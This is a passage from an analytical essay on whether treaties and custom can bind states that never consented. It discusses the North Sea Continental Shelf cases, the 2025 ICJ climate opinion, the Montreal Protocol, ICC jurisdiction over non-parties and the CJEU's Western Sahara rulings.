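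Denmark and the Netherlands, which had ratified the convention, argued that West Germany had accepted Article 6 through its conduct, even though it had only signed. West Germany had made no formal objection at the conference, had signed without a reservation, had once announced that it would ratify, and had cited the convention in claiming its own part of the shelf. The International Court of Justice found this evidence inconclusive. The judges asked why West Germany, if it had really intended to accept the convention, had not taken "the obvious step" of ratifying it. Even if it had ratified, it could have entered a reservation to Article 6.

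The judges said that only *estoppel* could have helped Denmark and the Netherlands. This rule prevents a state from denying a position it has clearly and consistently taken if others have relied on that position and been harmed as a result. If there had been evidence of such reliance, West Germany would have been held to Article 6 because of the harm to its neighbours, whether or not it had meant to consent.

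Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that Article 6 stated a customary rule, which bound West Germany without its consent. They claimed that the rule followed from the idea of a continental shelf. Since a coastal state's shelf is the continuation of its land under the sea, they reasoned, each part must belong to the nearest state. The judges accepted that most of a state's shelf lies closest to its own coast, but denied that every part of it must lie closest to that coast.

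That left the possibility that the convention had itself produced a customary rule. The judges accepted that this can happen and set out conditions for it:

- The treaty provision must be capable of serving as a general rule of law.
- Participation in the treaty must be widespread and representative, and include the states whose interests the rule specially affects, if participation alone is to be enough.
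- Otherwise, states must follow the rule in practice, extensively and almost uniformly, and in a way that shows they believe the law requires it. This can happen within a short time.

Article 6 met none of these requirements. It applied only when neighbours could not agree, it contained a vague exception for special circumstances, and states could opt out of it by reservation. The convention had 39 ratifications and accessions, which the judges considered too few. The judges saw about fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance, but more than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they may have been applying it. There was no evidence that the other states thought they had to use the method. According to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the Court decided the case by 11 votes to 6.

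West Germany won because the equidistance rule was not custom, rather than because it had refused the rule. The judges also wrote that customary rules must by their nature apply equally to all states, and that no state can exclude itself from them at will. If most coastal states had used equidistance because they thought the law required it, West Germany would have been bound by the rule even though it had not ratified the treaty.

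The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out that the test becomes harder to meet as more states join a treaty. What the parties do may only show that they are keeping the treaty, so fewer states remain whose practice can show that the rule is also custom. The few states outside a nearly universal treaty can therefore have a surprisingly strong argument that its rules do not bind them.

### The climate opinion of 2025

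The 1992 framework convention on climate change, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have nearly universal membership. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice considered what states outside these treaties owe. In an advisory opinion, which is influential but does not bind states, it held that customary international law independently requires every state to prevent significant harm to the climate system and to co-operate with other states in doing so.

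They traced the duty to prevent harm to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged land in the United States. A state does not breach this duty merely because harm occurs. It must act with due diligence, which means using all the means at its disposal, and a rich state must generally do more than a poor one. Nor can a state excuse itself because its own emissions are small, since the duty covers harm that many states cause together. (The same reasoning would help a coastal state whose fishery fifty others poison with a few barrels each.)

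The judges reasoned that the climate treaties, and how states carry them out, help show what due diligence requires. They did not say that the Paris Agreement binds non-parties. Full compliance with the treaties in good faith suggests that a party also substantially meets its customary duties, but does not guarantee it. A non-party that co-operates in an equivalent way may, in some cases, also meet those duties. One that does not co-operate has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law.

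A state's refusal to join therefore still makes a difference. A non-party does not have to submit a new national climate plan every five years, as parties to the Paris Agreement do, but it does not get the presumption in its favour that a compliant party enjoys. It can decline any particular treaty, since the judges said that states "are not required to conclude treaties". States must still make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action.

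Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025) doubts that a non-party could satisfy custom without at least co-operating closely with the treaty parties, and notes that the opinion contradicts views expressed by the United States and Saudi Arabia. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin connects the passage on non-parties to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The judges left open the possibility that a state outside the treaties could comply with custom, though it may well find compliance hard to prove. They did not say whether withdrawing could itself violate the duty to co-operate.

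The 2025 opinion is hard to reconcile with the North Sea judgment, in which the judges gave little weight to the practice of states that had joined the convention, because those states might only have been applying it. In the 2025 opinion, the parties' practice helped to define what all states owe. The best defence is that Denmark and the Netherlands needed that practice to prove a new rule, whereas the duty to prevent harm already existed and the treaties only made it more precise. This answers the objection only in part, because how demanding a general duty of care is depends almost entirely on the standard attached to it, and some states stayed out of the treaties because they rejected that standard.

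C could be in a similar position if wind carries the poison into A's fields. It already has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent such damage, whether or not it accepts the chemical treaty. The parties could cite their five-year deadline as evidence of what a careful state would do, but a treaty among thirty states is much weaker evidence of a general standard than treaties that almost every state has joined.

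### Whether custom is tacit consent

The climate opinion and the North Sea judgment both treat custom as binding on states that never agreed to it. Some defenders of the consent view reply that these states did agree, but silently. Besson describes custom as a combination of tacit consent and a right to dissent. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. A customary rule begins when the practice of many states converges.
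2. A state that goes along with the practice, and does not object while the rule is forming, tacitly consents to it.
3. A *persistent objector*, a state that openly and consistently opposes the rule while it is forming, is exempt from it.
4. So customary rules bind only states that have consented to them.

In the Anglo-Norwegian *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court gave some support to the third step. Britain argued that custom limited the baselines a state could draw across its bays to ten miles. The Court held that no such rule existed, and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast.

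The problem with the argument's second step, as Follesdal objected, is that silence need not be consent. A landlocked state may say nothing for decades about how to divide the seabed because the subject does not concern it. A poor state may lack the lawyers to follow every development, and another may stay silent because it fears a powerful neighbour. The International Law Commission reduces this problem by treating inaction as evidence only if it is deliberate and the state was in a position to react. These conditions make silence better evidence of what a state believes the law to be, but a state can believe that a rule exists without agreeing to it.

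Follesdal notes that the Commission made the same distinction, keeping the term *opinio juris* because it conveys legal conviction and not formal consent. A state that refrains from arresting a foreign president because it thinks the law forbids the arrest is acting on an obligation it thinks it already has, not offering to take on a new one.

It is also unclear what a silent state would have consented to. Custom is unwritten, and judges often give a rule its precise form years after the practice began. A state's earlier silence can hardly count as agreement to wording that nobody had yet proposed. Follesdal reports Pellet's complaint that the International Court tends to assert customary rules more than it proves them. According to Verfassungsblog, the judges in the climate opinion established the duty to prevent harm mainly by citing their own earlier decisions.

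New states pose a harder problem. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, had no opportunity to object to rules that formed before it existed. Besson thinks that new states can object too, and links the development of the doctrine in the 1960s to the self-determination of former colonies. Follesdal disagrees, quoting the Commission's statement that "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule", and concludes that a new state has no choice about existing custom. Follesdal seems right about the law as the Commission describes it. A defender of tacit consent could say that a new state accepts existing custom by choosing to become a state, but South Sudan's supposed consent would then be much like that of Hume's passenger, because it could have refused only by giving up independence.

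The persistent objector rule is the best evidence for the consent view, but it is quite narrow. To be exempt from a customary rule, a state must object before the rule is established and keep objecting, whereas many treaties let a party withdraw later. The exemption also does not apply to jus cogens, so South Africa could not have exempted itself from the ban on apartheid however long it protested.

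Even without these limits, an exemption for objectors would not show that the other states had consented. Some countries excuse pacifists from military service, but this does not mean that the other conscripts serve by consent. Besson's theory already treats a democracy's refusal as an exception to a rule's authority. Persistent objection fits that theory better as another such exception than as proof that states which do not object have tacitly consented.

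Follesdal concludes that calling custom a form of consent "only adds confusion". He explains why custom binds states by appealing to his principle of non-manipulation, since states that knowingly take part in a practice lead others to expect that they will continue. The principle applies clearly to a government that arrests an ambassador after relying on diplomatic immunity for decades, but less well to a state that never took part and so created no such expectation. Binding that state requires a further moral argument, such as the need for common rules that no single state can block.

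### Treaties said to hold against everyone

On one view, a treaty can affect outsiders before any custom forms, if the parties act in the general interest. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands, which lie between Sweden and Finland. Finland became independent in 1917, and in 1920 a committee of jurists advised the Council of the League of Nations that the ban still applied. The jurists accepted that Sweden had no contractual right under the 1856 agreement, which it had not signed. But they thought the great powers had settled the islands' status in the interest of Europe as a whole, so any state that held the islands had to respect that status, and any interested state, including Sweden, could insist on it.

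Finland's duty was attached to the territory, much as someone who buys a field may have to respect a neighbour's right of way across it. The jurists did not impose a duty on states with no connection to the islands. Governments relied on the jurists' advice only until 1921, when ten states, including Finland and Sweden, signed a new treaty that kept the islands unfortified and made them neutral.

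The International Court went further in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949). In September 1948 members of a Jewish militant group had shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine, in an Israeli-controlled part of Jerusalem. Israel was not yet a UN member, and the General Assembly asked whether the organisation could claim compensation from the responsible state even if that state was not a member. The judges answered that it could, because the fifty founding states represented the vast majority of the international community. In their view, such a group could create an organisation with "objective international personality", meaning a legal existence that non-members must also recognise.

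Israel had not consented to the Charter, so its consent cannot explain this result. But the judges did not hold that Israel had to obey the Charter. Any responsibility Israel had for the killing would have come from general international law, and the Charter only created the organisation that could bring the claim.

When the International Law Commission was drafting the rules that became the Vienna Convention, its rapporteur Humphrey Waldock proposed an article on these "objective regimes", under which outsiders that did not protest in time would have counted as accepting them. The Commission dropped the proposal because it doubted that states would agree to it, and left such cases to Articles 36 and 38. If a large enough group of states could bind outsiders merely by claiming to act for everyone, Article 34 would offer little protection. The thirty parties to the chemical treaty might set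 up a commission and ask C to recognise it as a legal person, but the 1949 opinion would not give that commission power to order C to close its plants.

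## Treaties that burden outsiders without binding them

The parties to the chemical treaty cannot order State C to close its plants, but they can still stop trading with C, divert a river that flows into it, or bomb the plants. None of this would give C an obligation under the treaty. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention concerns only the obligations and rights that a treaty creates, so it does not cover most of a treaty's effects on outsiders.

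### Four effects on an outsider

A treaty can do four different things to a state that stays out of it:

- impose a duty on it, as when the treaty declares that C must close its plants
- withhold something the parties were free to withhold, as when they agree to stop selling C spare parts
- take something the outsider had a claim to, as when they agree to divert river water that C has a right to share
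- use force against it, as when they agree to bomb C's plants

Under Article 34, C can ignore the duty. If the parties were free to stop selling C spare parts, C loses something useful when they stop, but they have not wronged it. The diversion and the bombing do wrong C, but under the rules on shared rivers and the United Nations Charter's ban on force rather than the law of treaties. Both acts would be just as unlawful if the parties had never made their treaty.

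The same principle governs all of these cases. Parties can waive the claims they hold against each other, but they cannot waive an outsider's claims. The argument for it is short:

1. If State A owes a duty to C, then C holds the matching claim against A.
2. Only the holder of a claim, or someone with the holder's authority, can waive it.
3. A treaty between A and other states expresses the consent of those states and not of C.
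4. So A owes C after the treaty whatever it owed C before.

If states A and B agree that each may pollute the lake they share, neither can complain about the other's waste. If state C also has a shore on the lake, it can complain about both, because it did not consent. For much the same reason, Germany could not give the Soviet Union a right to Brest, which belonged to Poland.

The principle also protects the parties' freedom. If each may refuse to trade with C, it seems they may agree to refuse together. But a joint refusal can do far more harm than separate ones. Competition law in many countries forbids all the shops in a town to agree to turn a customer away, though each may usually do so alone. International law has no such general rule for states. A joint refusal is still morally worrying, especially when the parties control something people cannot live without, such as a medicine.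 C's inhabitants may then have a claim to it that no government is free to ignore.

### The baseline problem

In May 1985 the United States announced a ban on trade with Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the following year that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state may stop trading with another whenever it wishes unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to continue. But the two states had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956 that gave Nicaragua a right to this trade, and the court found that the embargo breached that treaty.

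Whether an act withholds something or takes it therefore depends on a *baseline*, meaning what the outsider was entitled to before the new treaty. The new treaty cannot set this baseline, because if thirty states could decide by agreement what C had been entitled to, they could take anything from C and call it withholding. C's consent cannot set it either, because C's refusal to sign shows only that C has not given up whatever it had.

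Pavel uses Immanuel Kant's account of property to explain why a state's sovereign entitlements need shared rules. Someone who claims a field excludes everyone else from it, and so limits their freedom without asking them. Without common rules, people will disagree about where the field ends, and nobody has the authority to impose an answer. She argues that states are in the same position. Their entitlements depend on rules that apply to all states, and no single state or small group may make those rules for the rest.

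In the chemical dispute, this argument implies that neither the thirty parties nor C can define C's rights alone. C therefore cannot claim a right to poison its neighbours merely because it never agreed to stop. Lawyers find the baseline in earlier treaties and in custom. A moral argument may need a different baseline, because existing legal entitlements can be unfair.

### The Montreal Protocol

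The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. If the parties alone had cut production, factories could have moved to states outside the Protocol and sold from there. Article 4 therefore required the parties to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and, after an amendment, exports to them starting in 1993. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs.

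Article 4 also exempts a non-party from the trade bans if it behaves almost exactly as a party does. The meeting of the parties must find that the state fully complies with the Protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and the state must have reported the data to prove it. Complying with Article 4 means that the state must stop trading with other non-parties as well. It also has no vote on which chemicals the parties restrict next.

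The exemption shows that the bans target a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign. This helps answer a legal objection based on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in which many states had promised not to ban one another's goods. Parties to the Protocol could waive this promise among themselves, but they still owed it to members of the trade agreement outside the Protocol. To justify the bans against those members, they had to rely on the agreement's exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. These exceptions do not allow arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same situation, so a non-party that had given up CFCs and still lost its trade would have had a strong complaint. No government ever brought a formal case against the bans.

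The moral baseline was more contentious. A state that keeps releasing CFCs exposes people everywhere to more ultraviolet radiation, and it is hard to see how any state could have a right to do that without limit. But rich states had caused most of the damage, and poorer ones were only beginning to make refrigerators in large numbers. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay to phase out CFCs. Without that fund, the trade bans would have pressed poor states to bear the costs of a problem that others had made, and it would have been much harder to argue that the parties were only withholding what was theirs.

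Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Protocol, but its trade bans can still affect states that reject part of it. Article 4 treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A 2016 amendment restricts hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and from 2033 the bans will cover trade in them with states that have not accepted the amendment.

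### Fishing on the high seas

Nobody owns the fish in the high seas, so there is no exporter or importer who can refuse to trade. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, all states have the right for their nationals to fish there, subject to conditions that include a duty to cooperate with other states in conserving the fish.

The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement applies to fish that move between coastal zones and the high seas, such as some cod, and to fish that migrate long distances, such as tuna. Regional organisations set the catch limits. Under Article 8(4), only states that belong to the relevant organisation, or that agree to apply its rules, may catch the fish those rules cover.

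Suppose State G has joined the 1982 convention but not the 1995 agreement, and sends its trawlers to a fishery managed by an organisation it refuses to join. G can argue that it had a freedom to fish, that it never gave this freedom up, and that other states cannot give it up on G's behalf. If G is right, Article 8(4) takes away that freedom, and the waiver principle makes the article ineffective against G.

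The parties can reply that G was never free to fish without restraint. In 1982, G accepted a duty to cooperate, and a state that ignores every catch limit while others keep to them is not cooperating. On this view, the 1995 agreement only spells out conditions already attached to G's right to fish.

The reply is convincing if G refuses all limits, but less so if G offers to follow a scientific limit on the total catch but objects to how the organisation divides it. Existing members often divide the total according to past catches, which favours the states whose fleets did most to deplete the stock. A duty to cooperate does not obviously require G to accept whatever share the members offer. The 1995 agreement partly meets this concern. It allows states with a real interest in a fishery to join the organisation that manages it, and when the organisation decides what a new member may catch,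 it must consider, among other things, the needs of coastal communities that depend on fishing.

The agreement also limits how its parties can enforce its rules against outsiders. They must deter non-party vessels from fishing in ways that undermine the rules, but only through measures that international law allows. They can refuse to let such vessels land their catch, since states generally control access to their own ports. The agreement's rules on boarding at sea apply only to vessels of states that have ratified it.

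In 1994, as Pavel recounts, Canada excluded disputes over fisheries enforcement in the northwest Atlantic from the jurisdiction it had granted to the International Court of Justice. Two days later, it adopted legislation that would let it board foreign vessels in international waters. In March 1995, Canadian officers fired warning shots and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas. The European Union had formally rejected the catch limit that Canada was defending. Spain sued, but in 1998 the Court found that Canada's exclusion left it without jurisdiction. Although Canada may well have been correct that the fish needed protecting, it had no right to police Spanish ships there without Spain's consent, and other states could not have given it that right by agreeing to the limit.

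### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 12, the Court can generally act if the accused is a national of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, or the crime took place on such a state's territory. The Court can therefore try an American soldier accused of torturing prisoners in Afghanistan, which is a party to the Statute, even though the United States is not.

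American officials objected that letting the International Criminal Court try an American soldier for alleged crimes in Afghanistan binds the United States to a treaty it rejected, the Rome Statute. The usual reply is that the Statute imposes no duty on the United States, which does not have to arrest anyone or hand over evidence. The soldier is subject to the Court because he acted in Afghanistan, which is a party to the Statute. An Afghan court can likewise try a tourist who kills someone in Kabul without his consent or his government's. On this argument, if Afghanistan can try the soldier itself, it can ask an international court to do so.

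This reply is strong, but it assumes that handing a case to an international court changes nothing else. The critics point out that crimes of this kind often involve official policy, so a trial in The Hague may amount to a judgment on a government that did not agree to be judged and cannot settle the matter by negotiating with Afghanistan. This disadvantages the United States, but to show that it also wrongs the United States, the critics have to identify a prior right that the Court violates. A state has no general right to keep its nationals out of foreign courts. The *Lotus* judgment allowed Turkey to try a French officer over France's objection, even though he had been on a French ship on the high seas.

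The waiver principle raises the question of how much jurisdiction Afghanistan could give the International Criminal Court. In 2014 Afghanistan agreed that only the United States would prosecute members of the American forces stationed there. Some lawyers conclude that it therefore had no jurisdiction over them to pass on. Others answer that Afghanistan only promised not to hold such trials itself and kept its underlying authority over crimes on its soil. In 2020 the Court's judges authorised an investigation that could cover American personnel, but they did not settle the effect of such agreements.

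Serving heads of state raise a harder problem because customary international law protects them from arrest by other states. The parties to the Rome Statute gave up this immunity for their own leaders in Article 27, but they could not give it up for the leaders of non-parties. Russia is not a party, but in March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for its president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of children from Ukraine, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Mongolia had a duty as a party to carry out the warrant, but it did not arrest Putin when he visited in September 2024.

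The Court's appeals judges had held in 2019 that custom never gave heads of state immunity from international courts. If so, the warrant took no right away from Russia. But Mongolian police would have made the arrest, and Russia could say that its president still had immunity from Mongolia. By the judges' reasoning, Mongolia would only have been acting for the Court, but many governments and lawyers remain unconvinced. They disagree about what immunity custom gave the president in the first place, and neither Mongolia's consent to the Statute nor Russia's refusal of it can settle that.

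The parties deferred more to non-parties on aggression. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the Court cannot try nationals of a non-party for that crime, even if they attacked a party. This is odd in principle, since a victim of aggression has as much reason to want a trial as a victim of torture. The rule reflects what governments would accept when the accused would nearly always be another state's leaders.

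### Western Sahara and presumed consent

A people without a recognised state can also be an outsider to a treaty. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony on the Atlantic coast. The Front Polisario, a movement that seeks independence for the territory, has been in conflict with Morocco since the 1970s. In 2019 the European Union approved two agreements with Morocco that also applied to Western Sahara. One gave European boats access to the territory's waters, and the other lowered tariffs on its farm produce.

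The European Commission had consulted people in the territory and found them largely in favour, though the Polisario refused to take part. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Western Sahara* (2024) summarises the judgments of 4 October 2024, in which the judges held that the Commission had consulted the wrong people. The right of self-determination belongs to the people of Western Sahara, the Sahrawi, and not to whoever lives there now. The judges accepted figures that put the Sahrawi at about 500,000, with half in refugee camps in Algeria, a quarter in the area under Moroccan control and a quarter elsewhere. The Commission estimated that only 25 per cent of the territory's present population is of Sahrawi origin.

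The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the Sahrawi people as a third party whose consent the agreements needed. The General Court, the lower EU court, had reasoned in 2021 that the agreements imposed an obligation on the Sahrawi by letting Morocco exercise powers in the territory. The Court of Justice disagreed, because Moroccan permits changed the people's legal situation but did not require them to do anything. It held that the agreements still needed their consent, because carrying out an agreement in a territory can violate its people's right to self-determination even if the agreement imposes no duties on them.

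The remedy came from EU law. The judges confirmed the annulment of the decisions by the Council, where the member states' governments meet, to approve the agreements. They did not declare the agreements themselves void between the European Union and Morocco. An outsider harmed by a treaty between states with no such court would usually have nowhere to bring this complaint.

The judges also held that the people's consent may be presumed if the agreement imposes no obligation on them and gives them a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit from the territory's resources. The benefit must be proportional to how far the resources are exploited. The agreement must also guarantee sustainable use and include regular checks that the benefit reaches the people. The 2019 agreements failed because they gave the Sahrawi no such benefit.

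The ruling lets a large enough benefit to the Sahrawi people stand in for their consent. This is hard to reconcile with the judges' holding that the agreements needed that consent whether they harmed or benefited the people. Cucca (2025), in *The Court of Justice of the European Union and the Western Sahara*, objects that the ruling replaces the will of the Sahrawi people with Morocco's.

A scattered people without elections is in some ways like an unconscious patient. A doctor may presume that the patient consents to a life-saving operation, but that presumption ends if the patient says no. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, the presumption that a state accepts a right likewise ends when the state indicates otherwise. The judges, however, held that the Polisario's objection is not enough by itself to end the presumption, although representatives of the people can still try to prove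 that an agreement fails the conditions. This makes some sense if, as the Commission had argued, nobody knows how many Sahrawi the Polisario speaks for. It would be better to describe the result as a rule about when others may use a people's resources for its benefit, because calling it consent suggests that the people made a decision.

The judges let the tariff agreement's approval stand for another year to preserve legal certainty and avoid serious consequences for the European Union's dealings with other countries. The fisheries agreement had already expired in 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2022 of 2 October 2025* (2025) approved the signing of a new tariff agreement two days before the year ran out. The new agreement again extends the lower tariffs to goods from Western Sahara. In 2022, those tariffs saved exporters and importers €44.4 million in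 duties on goods worth €590 million. To meet the Court's conditions, the European Union promised funding for water, energy and other projects in the region, more humanitarian aid for the refugee camps in Algeria, and a monitoring mechanism.

Some of this plainly helps the Sahrawi, but it probably does not meet the test. The decision names no sum for the projects or the aid, so nobody can tell from it whether the benefit is proportional. Projects in the territory will mostly reach its present inhabitants, three quarters of whom are not Sahrawi. Aid to the camps does reach the Sahrawi, but it comes from European donors and need not rise when the territory exports more tomatoes. Petrangeli, in *EU-Morocco Trade and the Western Sahara*, calls the new agreement legally fragile and thinks it only partly complies with the judgments.

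The Polisario has asked the General Court to annul the decision, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 27 December 2025* (2026). The campaign group Western Sahara Resource Watch's *The CJEU Court Cases* lists that case and another, on the labelling of goods, as pending. In November 2025 a motion in the European Parliament to block the new labels fell one vote short. OKDIARIO's *El acuerdo UE-Marruecos lleva un año aplicado provisionalmente*, a Spanish newspaper article critical of the agreement, reported in October 2026 that the agreement still applied only provisionally and that the Parliament had not voted on it.

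### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The Sahrawi had a claim because they have the right to make decisions about the territory. Treaties also harm many people who have no such right, such as the workers in C who lose their jobs when the parties stop buying the chemical. The *all-affected principle* would include them too, because it holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it.

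The principle is attractive because governments easily ignore foreigners. A minister who votes for a trade ban answers to voters at home, and foreign workers who lose their jobs because of it cannot vote against her. If the point of democracy is to give people some control over the decisions that shape their lives, it is hard to see why a border should matter. Lefkowitz notes that some writers have concluded that people affected by events in other states should elect a global parliament.

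The principle that everyone affected by a treaty should have a say in it is hard to limit, because almost everything affects someone. A treaty that lowers the price of wheat affects every farmer and every household that buys bread. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we cannot even list the people affected before a decision, because who is affected depends on what is decided. To be safe, nearly everyone would need a say on nearly everything. Robert Nozick had earlier objected that being affected often gives a person no claim at all. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice may matter enormously to each of them, but they are not entitled to a vote on it. States do differ from suitors, but a defender of the principle must still explain which effects count, and this leads back to the question of what people are entitled to.

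One narrower version counts only effects on *fundamental interests*, such as life, health and subsistence, which excludes most of the wheat buyers and all of the suitors. Lefkowitz argues that even serious effects do not always require common decisions. States may choose whether to make rules together if they can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings so that neither threatens the other's fundamental interests. They have a duty to accept common rules only when they cannot treat each other justly without them. He thinks this duty currently covers little more than rules against aggression and interference, and rules that make states responsible for cross-border pollution.

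On this view, neither C nor the parties have a right to a say in how the other runs its factories until the wind carries the poison over the border. But some states cannot limit their dealings with others. A poor country that sells one crop to one buyer cannot withdraw from trade without great hardship, so its freedom to stay out of the buyer's arrangements may be worth little.

Laura Valentini defends another version, which gives people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. One of her examples is that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British do. Lefkowitz replies that in the long run both have an equal interest in how the world limits warming, even if they would prefer different limits. But a family that may lose its land to the sea seems to have more at stake than one that may pay more for heating, although both care about the same policy. The more serious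 problem with Valentini's proposal is that, in practice, every government will claim that its people have the most to lose.

A third version gives a say to people who are subject to a decision, rather than those affected by it. People are subject to a decision if it claims to command them or if others will coerce them to obey it. Soldiers of non-parties who may face trial at the International Criminal Court would qualify, while foreign workers who lose a customer would not. This fits the ordinary idea that citizens should control the laws they live under, but it leaves out people who suffer badly from decisions that never command them to do anything, such as coastal people whose fishery other states ruin by dumping toxic waste.

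Western Sahara shows that being affected, or even governed, can also be too weak a basis for a say in a treaty. The settlers there feel the effects of the trade agreements directly and live under Moroccan rule, while the refugees in Algeria live under neither Moroccan nor European rule. If a say went to those most affected or subject to the rules, a state could take over a territory, settle it with its own people and then ask them to approve the result. The judges avoided this by asking whose territory it was. A principle about affected interests can still require a government to protect the settlers' livelihoods, but it should not let the settlers sell what belongs to the refugees.

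Outsiders can also have a say without having a veto. In 2015 the International Court of Justice said that a state planning a project that may seriously harm a neighbour must first assess the likely environmental damage and, if the risk is confirmed, notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith about how to reduce the risk. The neighbour can object and propose changes, but it cannot block the project merely by refusing consent. Similarly, the parties ought to hear from C's workers before the trade ban starts, and perhaps give them time to find other work, even though C has no claim to keep the parties as customers.

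## Whether states may be held to rules they refuse

Five states share a stormy coast. Each could build a weather station at sea for $3 million, and each station would save every one of the five $1 million in storm damage. The stations broadcast their warnings by radio, so a state that builds nothing hears them too. In millions of dollars, the states' gains and losses are:

| States that build | Net result for each builder | Net result for each state that does not build |
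|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

All five do better if everyone builds than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a state that does not build saves 3 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own station. If four build, the fifth gains 4 by holding out, twice what it would gain by joining.

The five states could sign a treaty under which none has to build until all have ratified. A state that believed the others would keep to this condition would ratify, because it would gain 2 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. But if one state refused, the other four would still gain 1 each by building without it, so they would have a reason to drop the condition, and the holdout knows this. Four states would therefore probably build while the fifth benefited without contributing.

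Suppose there is also a sixth state, which is landlocked. It could pay 3 for another station, which would save each coastal state another 1, but it would gain nothing from any of the six stations. Like the holdout, it refuses to sign, so the treaty binds neither of them. The holdout refuses because it wants the others to pay for its safety, while the landlocked state refuses because it does not want to pay for theirs. The coastal states could remove the landlocked state's reason for refusing by giving it 0.6 each, which would cover its costs and leave each of them 0.4 better off.

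If consent is necessary, neither the landlocked state nor the holdout can be held to rules it refuses. That conclusion is much more appealing for the landlocked state, so a good alternative to consent should distinguish between the two cases.

### What the right to refuse costs

*The Consent Problem in International Law* (Guzman, 2011) argues that lawyers have become too attached to consent. If any affected state can refuse a change in the law, only changes that benefit all of them can pass. This blocks harmful reforms, but also reforms that would help nearly everyone. If the station treaty needed the consent of all six states, the landlocked one could prevent a total gain of 12 to avoid losing 3.

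States can cope with this problem by paying those that would lose, or by relying on custom or the Security Council, but Guzman thinks none of these is enough. Paying the landlocked state to join also gives a coastal state a reason to pretend that it does not mind storms, so that it will be paid too.

His description fits some cases better than others. A state that refuses a new treaty usually cannot stop the rest from concluding it, just as the holdout cannot stop the other four from building. It exempts itself from the treaty's burdens, which is a different problem from a veto. Guzman's remedy is fairly mild. He wants governments to give more weight to *soft law*, the non-binding standards that international organisations and tribunals produce, and to expect one another to comply with it. He also points to the European Union, whose institutions can decide some matters over a member's objection.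 But the members agreed to give the institutions this power, so the example does not show that others may take away a state's right to refuse without its consent.

The storm warnings are a *public good*, meaning that nobody on the coast can be kept from using them and one harbour's use leaves no less for the next. The right to refuse damages some public goods more than others. One capable state can deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth on everyone's behalf, but a single country that refuses to vaccinate can keep alive a disease that other states are trying to eradicate.

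Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined whether states were giving up consent in order to provide global public goods in three areas: competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal bodies and unilateral action. States have never agreed on a worldwide treaty against cartels, for example, but in 1945 an American appeals court held that American law could apply to agreements foreign companies made abroad if the companies intended to affect the American market and did so. A foreign company may therefore have to follow rules that its own government never accepted. Krisch has some sympathy with the moral case against consent but calls it one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who should decide.

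Guzman's criticism still allows that consent is good for the sovereignty of the state that exercises it. Pavel denies even this. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state is sovereign only if it can govern itself without others interfering.
2. Whether it can do so depends on what other states are free to do.
3. If states are bound only by rules they accept, each may refuse or abandon the rules that protect the others.
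4. So when every state has an unlimited freedom to refuse, no state's sovereignty is secure.
5. States that value sovereignty therefore have reason to want some rules that bind all of them, whether or not each one consents.

One of Pavel's examples is Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, which provides procedures for settling disputes over whether a treaty is valid. Cuba, China, Russia and others entered reservations to it, and Cuba insisted that the parties to a dispute must agree on how to settle it. Pavel thinks that such reservations make every state less safe from coerced treaties, because a victim cannot take its complaint to an impartial body. The reservations do reduce protection, but less than she suggests, because Article 66 gives the International Court of Justice a role only in disputes about *jus cogens* and leaves disputes about coercion to non-binding conciliation.

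Withdrawal raises the same worry. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court after the Court's prosecutor began to examine killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Lister would make states wait six months to a year before they can leave a court's jurisdiction, but Pavel replies that governments can plan further ahead than that. The Court still kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member, and in March 2025 Duterte was arrested and sent to The Hague.

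Pavel's argument is convincing for the rules that make sovereignty possible, such as the ban on invading a neighbour, but less so for a duty to contribute to common projects. A state that declines to pay for weather stations does not interfere with anyone's self-government. Pavel answers that states which cannot solve common problems are less able to look after their own citizens, and that this ability is the core of their sovereignty. But if anything that helps a government serve its people counts as protecting its sovereignty, almost any useful rule could be imposed on a state on those grounds.

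She proposes a new Vienna Convention that would list subjects on which a majority or supermajority of states could bind the rest. These subjects might include the use of force, climate change, the global commons, compulsory settlement of disputes and the worst abuses of people. The convention would at first apply only to states that joined it, and would later become customary law. The plan therefore begins with consent, and a state that wanted to keep its right to refuse could stay out and object persistently while the custom formed.

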